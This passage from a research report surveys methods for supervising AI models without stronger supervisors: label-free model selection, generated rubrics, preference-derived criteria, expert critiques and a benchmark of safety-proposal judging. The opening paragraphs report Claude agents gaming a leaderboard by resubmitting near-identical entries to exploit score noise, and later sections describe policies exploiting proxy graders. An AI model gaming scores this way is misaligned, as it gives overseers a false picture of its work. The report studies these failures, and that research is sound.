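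The organisation Arcadia Impact had more trouble with its agents. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes its teams of four to six Claude agents, which competed on a leaderboard. One agent decided that the score was mostly noise and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row, hoping that one would score well by chance. Telling an agent what the score is for may not prevent this. A reader commented that Claude had similarly tried different random seeds in a personal project after being told that only a hidden test counted.

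In Arcadia Impact's most successful run, the score reached its maximum almost immediately. Once the agents could no longer raise their leaderboard score, they devised harder tests of their own and used them to improve their methods. The researchers repeated the run and saw roughly the same behaviour.

### Choosing a method without correct labels

The two methods above use no correct labels in training, but the agents needed correct labels to discover that these methods worked better than the alternatives. They could not have learned this from the weak supervisor. This limits the comparison with people supervising a model more capable than themselves. Those people could run any of these methods, but they would have no server they could use to find out which one works best.

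Developers could choose a method on tasks with known answers and hope that it also works elsewhere. The method that failed on code shows the risk. A developer might have picked it for its results on chat, confirmed it on mathematics with a PGR of 0.75, and then applied it to code, where it made the student worse. Without correct labels for code, the developer might never have noticed. Canavan and colleagues warn of such silent failures because people most want label-free methods where they can't check the results.

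Choosing a method takes far fewer correct labels than training does. Li and Cai proved something similar about choosing a supervisor. With 400 labelled examples and a student that is right about 75% of the time, the standard error of the student's accuracy is about 2.2 percentage points. If the supervisor and the ceiling are 20 points apart, that error is 0.11 on the PGR scale. A developer could easily tell a method with a PGR of 0.75 from one below zero, but not one at 0.97 from one at 0.93.

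Doing without even these labels is harder. *AgentSSL* (2026), which tests agents that build machine-learning systems from partly labelled data, describes model selection without a large labelled set as an open problem. Some researchers use statistics from the models' own predictions, but these work better on some datasets than on others. Others label only a small number of examples, chosen to best distinguish the candidate models, which requires somebody who can label them correctly.

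For now, agents improve a measure, and people also have to judge whether the improvement is real and will hold elsewhere. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, cite the Anthropic experiment as an example of this early form of automation. They argue that people make systematic mistakes in such judgments. When agents learn to produce research that people approve of, the remaining errors will tend to be those reviewers are least likely to catch.

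Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will eventually help train agents to judge research work that has no clear score, such as project plans. Checking whether a method had worked there would require someone who could already recognise good judgments about research plans, which is the ability the training is meant to produce.

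## Writing rubrics without a stronger model

A company training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to write its rubrics. Other developers may be unable to use a stronger model, for example because patient records cannot legally leave a hospital. A small model can be trained to write rubrics, as RubricGen-4B was, but a strong model still has to write the training examples.

Developers without a stronger model have to get the information for their rubrics from other sources. Some methods need only a list of questions, some need people's choices between answers, and the most demanding need thousands of expert critiques. Nearly all the experiments used a stronger model at some stage, if only to prepare data or grade the final test, which affects how much they prove.

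### Rubrics that test one another

*GenRubric*, from August 2026, presents a way to improve a model's rubric writing with questions alone. It relies on the idea that rubrics written independently for the same question will leave out different things. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The rubric writer produces eight rubrics for a question.
2. A separate model, which doesn't change during training, writes one answer for each rubric with that rubric in view.
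3. The same separate model checks every answer against the criteria of all eight rubrics.
4. Reinforcement learning makes a rubric more likely if the answer written from it did well on all eight.

The main reward for rubric $i$ is

$$r_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{s_{ij}}{P_j}$$

Here $m$ is the number of usable rubrics, $s_{ij}$ is the number of points the answer written from rubric $i$ earns on rubric $j$, and $P_j$ is the maximum number of points on rubric $j$.

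Take three rubrics for the garlic question, with equal weights, and suppose that each answer covers only what its own rubric asks for.

| Criteria in the rubric | Its answer's score on rubric 1 | On rubric 2 | On rubric 3 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: botulism warning, method | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 2: method, type of oil | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 3: botulism warning, method, type of oil | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

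The most complete rubric scores highest, although nobody specified that the warning matters. Smaller terms in the reward favour rubrics and criteria that separate the answers, and penalise any criterion that always gives the same verdicts as another. For the 8-billion-parameter model, most of the gain came from the main reward, which raised the rank correlation with experts' rubrics from 0.324 to 0.438. The other terms brought it to 0.452.

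This reward measures agreement between rubrics, not whether they are right. If none of the eight rubrics mentions botulism, an answer gains nothing by warning about it. If one rubric assigns 40% of its weight to that warning, the seven answers without it each lose 0.05, so training slightly favours the rubric that includes the warning. But a rubric with a false requirement gets the same advantage, unless another rubric penalises the error. If all eight rubrics equated missing evidence about ivermectin with proof of no effect, they would reinforce one another.

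The test used 700 questions on medicine, finance, law and research reports, all with experts' rubrics. Eight models answered each question, and the researchers compared the rankings from generated rubrics with those from the experts' rubrics.

| Rubric writer | Rank correlation with experts' rubrics | Pairs of answers ordered as by experts' rubrics | Rubric length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenRubric-14B | 0.457 | 60.9% | 1,266 |
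| GenRubric-8B | 0.452 | 60.9% | 1,253 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.434 | 58.0% | 647 |
| GenRubric-4B | 0.427 | 59.4% | 1,199 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.406 | 53.8% | 511 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.367 | 51.9% | 348 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.275 | 41.7% | 299 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (GenRubric-8B before training) | 0.169 | 40.3% | 236 |

The trained 8B model outperformed much larger general models, although its lead over GPT-5.2 was small. In medicine, it scored 0.321 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.312. In professional fields absent from training, GenRubric-14B had a correlation of 0.331, compared with 0.193 for GPT-5.2.

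The trained models' rubrics are about twice as long as GPT-5.2's, probably because the reward favours covering anything another rubric might include. In the medical experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, rubrics that mostly listed things to include led a policy to write long, padded answers. The GenRubric experiments only compared rankings and didn't involve training a policy, so they can't show whether the same would happen with these rubrics.

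The method also relied on more than questions alone. Before the reinforcement learning, the models learned from 207,000 rubrics that other models had generated. The researchers name neither those models nor the separate model that wrote and checked the answers. Without training on those rubrics first, the 8B model reached only 0.281 and the 14B model 0.256. Both had started below 0.17, so the training signal is informative, but the models needed the rubrics to compete with GPT-5.2.

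### Criteria from 70 preferences

A small number of human choices can also supply information that a model lacks. Sun and colleagues learned their criteria from about 36,600 pairs of answers. Auto-Rubric, the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025), needed only 70 pairs to produce a single rubric that is used on every question.

For each pair of answers, Qwen3-32B proposes criteria that would explain why people preferred one, then uses them to judge the pair. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises the criteria and tries again, up to ten times. On the RM-Bench benchmark, revising without checking the criteria this way gave slightly worse results than a single draft, while revising with the check added 2 points.

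A program then removes repetition. It turns each criterion into a vector, so that criteria with similar meanings point in similar directions, and looks for a set with a high *coding rate*:

$$C=\tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I+\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n}E^{\top}E\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of criteria, the columns of $E$ are their vectors, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. With natural logarithms and vectors of length 1, a single criterion gives a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate unchanged, but an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. At each step, the program adds the criterion that raises the rate most. New criteria had stopped helping after seven batches of ten pairs. Xie and colleagues then arranged the roughly 60 remaining criteria under five headings, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the request.

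The table gives accuracy on RewardBench 2, a test of how well graders recognise the better answer. It includes results for a general grading prompt that requires no preference data and comes from another benchmark, Arena-Hard.

| Grader | No guidance | Arena-Hard prompt | Auto-Rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.80% | not reported | 45.36% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.37% | 78.93% | 80.91% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55% | 83.22% | 82.27% |
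| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.70% | 84.99% | 86.90% |

With the rubric, Qwen3-8B scored higher than a same-sized reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs (78.20%). However, a good general prompt accounted for more than half of Qwen3-8B's gain, and the prompt did slightly better than the rubric for Qwen3-32B. Across four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric beat the prompt by 2 to 3 points for both Qwen models. The rubric barely helped Llama-3.1-8B, which remained far behind.

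Qwen3-8B's result depended on a stronger model, since Qwen3-32B wrote the criteria it used. Qwen3-32B's gain of 6.7 points is more relevant to a developer without a stronger model, because Qwen3-32B graded with criteria it had derived itself from human preferences. Xie and colleagues compared three models as rubric writers. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best grader of the three, but on RewardBench 2 its criteria helped other graders less than Qwen3-32B's did.

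A rubric this general can't mention details specific to one question, such as botulism. It also may not help with pairs chosen to mislead graders. On RubricBench, which contains such pairs, Gemini 3 Flash did no better with Auto-Rubric than with rubrics it wrote in the ordinary way.

### Teaching the grader to reject bad rubrics

If no stronger model or expert has checked a rubric, the grader needs protection against a bad one. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, first measured how much harm bad rubrics do. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models as graders and gave them rubrics that the same models had written before this training. They compared how good and bad rubrics affected the grading of 300 difficult pairs of answers.

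| Rubric | Tulu 3 grader | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated good by GPT-5 | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated poor by GPT-5 | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A random rubric made little difference, but a poor one lowered each grader's accuracy by more than 10 points. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on whether they distinguished the preferred answer from the other one, which explains some of this drop. Still, poor rubrics clearly led the graders to wrong verdicts that they would often have avoided without a rubric.

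The remedy, also called C2, uses about 5,000 pairs of answers with a recorded preference. For each pair, the model writes 16 rubrics and judges the pair with each. A rubric is helpful if it makes the model favour the correct answer more strongly than it did without a rubric, or switch to it from the wrong one. A rubric is misleading if it makes the model favour the wrong answer more strongly, or switch to it from the correct one. Suppose that without a rubric the model gives the correct answer a 60% chance. A rubric that raises this to 80% is helpful, one that lowers it to 30% is misleading, and one that lowers it to 55% is neither.

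Kawabata and Sugawara take the most helpful and the most misleading rubric for each pair and use them to train two copies of the model. One copy learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The other learns to grade, and must label a rubric helpful or misleading before giving its verdict. If it labels the rubric misleading, it judges the pair again without the rubric.

| Grader | Tulu 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
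|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same preferences, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| The same grader with its base model's rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| The same grader with Qwen3-32B's rubrics | 70.4% | 78.4% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |

Averaged over four benchmarks, C2 worked as well for Qwen3-8B as rubrics from a model four times the size. For Tulu 3, C2 added only 3.3 points, while the larger model's rubrics added 15.4. A weaker model apparently benefits much more from rubrics written by a stronger model and has more trouble identifying reliable ones.

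The ability to reject a rubric helped most when good rubrics were rare. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, the Qwen3 grader trained with C2 was right about 70% of the time, compared with 52% without this training. The Tulu 3 grader was right 46% of the time with the training and 39% without it. When nine in ten rubrics were good, however, C2 made the Tulu 3 grader slightly worse, because the grader rejected some useful rubrics. In a separate test, replacing the trained grader with an ordinary one lowered accuracy more than replacing the trained rubric writer did.

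C2 doesn't need a stronger model to write rubrics, but its preference data came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers that GPT-4 scored. In principle, a developer could use human preferences instead. The rubric-writing model also gets both answers before it writes a rubric, so each rubric is written for one comparison and might not work for other answers to the same question.

Kawabata and Sugawara also used the graders to choose between a policy's answers and then trained the policy on those choices. On a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4o, Tulu 3's length-controlled win rate rose from 12.8% to 25.0% with C2 and to 19.0% with the grader that used no rubrics. Qwen3-8B's rose from 37.4% to 40.9% with C2 and to 38.2% with the other grader.

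### Expert critiques during training

Experts can do more than choose between two answers. If they have already written rubrics for similar questions, a model can use those rubrics as examples, as in *RubricRAG*. Experts can also criticise the policy's answers during training, when they can see which tricks it has learned.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this in two settings. Qwen3-8B learned to write short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan the first experiment for a research project on AI alignment. In each setting, a copy of the model from before training served as a cheap grader, or *proxy*. A stronger model stood in for a human "expert", with Claude Opus 4.1 grading stories and Opus 4.5 grading research plans. The expert wrote a detailed critique before giving a score out of 100.

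In the version with rubrics, training goes as follows:

1. The policy writes new answers, and the expert criticises and scores some of them.
2. The expert model compares its own grading of ten answers with the proxy's and writes a rubric to correct the differences. It does this 10 or 20 times, and the proxy uses the three rubrics that bring its scores closest to the expert's.
3. The policy trains against the proxy for 50 steps.
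4. The expert scores 100 fresh answers. If the scores haven't clearly fallen, training continues. If they have, the policy has begun to exploit the proxy, and the process returns to the first step.

Ye and Benton also tried fine-tuning the proxy on the expert's critiques, with fresh critiques at fixed intervals. They measured the results as performance gap recovered, where 0% is the policy's score before training (the usual definition uses the supervisor's score) and 100% is the policy's score after training directly on the expert's scores.

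| What the proxy received | Qwen3-8B, stories | Haiku 4.5, research plans |
|---|---|---|
| Only the expert's grading instructions | 8% | 39% |
| Rubrics based on the expert's critiques | up to 35% | about 35% |
| Fine-tuning on fewer critiques | about 80% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning on more critiques | 100% | 100% |

For stories, rubrics recovered about a third of the gap using roughly 3,000 expert judgments, a fiftieth of the number needed to train directly on the expert's scores. Nearly all the improvement came before the first rubric update. Once the policy had learned to exploit the proxy, new rubrics could not bring the proxy's scores as close to the expert's as those scores had been at the start. For research plans, rubrics did no better than the plain instructions.

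Fine-tuning worked much better but took more expert judgments. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer judgments than direct training, and all of it with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. The expert's written critiques were essential, because a proxy that learned only from scores became exploitable within 200 steps of every update. Learning from critiques alone worked as well as learning from both critiques and scores.

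Even the smaller numbers would be a lot of work for people. At 20 minutes each, 3,000 critiques would take 1,000 hours. Ye and Benton used most of the judgments in the rubric experiments to choose between rubrics and check for exploitation, steps a developer can't safely skip.

The expert model also graded the final results, so the recovery figures measure its ratings rather than the quality of the stories or plans. Because the expert was much stronger than the policy, the experiment resembles people supervising a model whose work they can still judge. It doesn't show what would happen if the policy were stronger than the expert. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

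### Judging research proposals

A model can replace the human expert only if it judges the work roughly as an expert would. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research, where people often disagree and no program can check the answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings.

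Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Among ratings that researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, agreement was 68%. Baig and colleagues built the test from these confident ratings, keeping 92 pairs in which the same researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would agree with 77% of these choices.

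The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%. The other models scored as low as 41%, and none did clearly better than guessing. Each score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable, but the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers is probably real. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other demanding tasks.

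Fable 5's accuracy rose from 46% without guidance to 60% when it saw the rubric that the researchers had used. Adding examples of researchers' preferences improved some models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, and made others worse, including Opus 5. Based on the models' explanations, Baig and colleagues concluded that the models often used the examples to learn simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked.

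Some of the models' mistakes look correctable. The rubric told judges not to focus on how well each proposal answered the question it responded to, but the models focused on that anyway. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals responded to different questions, which implies it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs that shared a question. When the researchers removed the question from those 18 pairs, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points. The models' preferences also shifted by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

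The low scores matter for the experiment with Haiku 4.5 because its expert, Opus 4.5, was among the models whose results on *TASTE* were consistent with guessing. Scoring a plan for a first experiment is a different task from choosing between two proposals, and Opus 4.5 may be better at scoring plans. If it isn't, a policy that recovered 100% of the gap had learned to satisfy a judge that experienced researchers would often disagree with.
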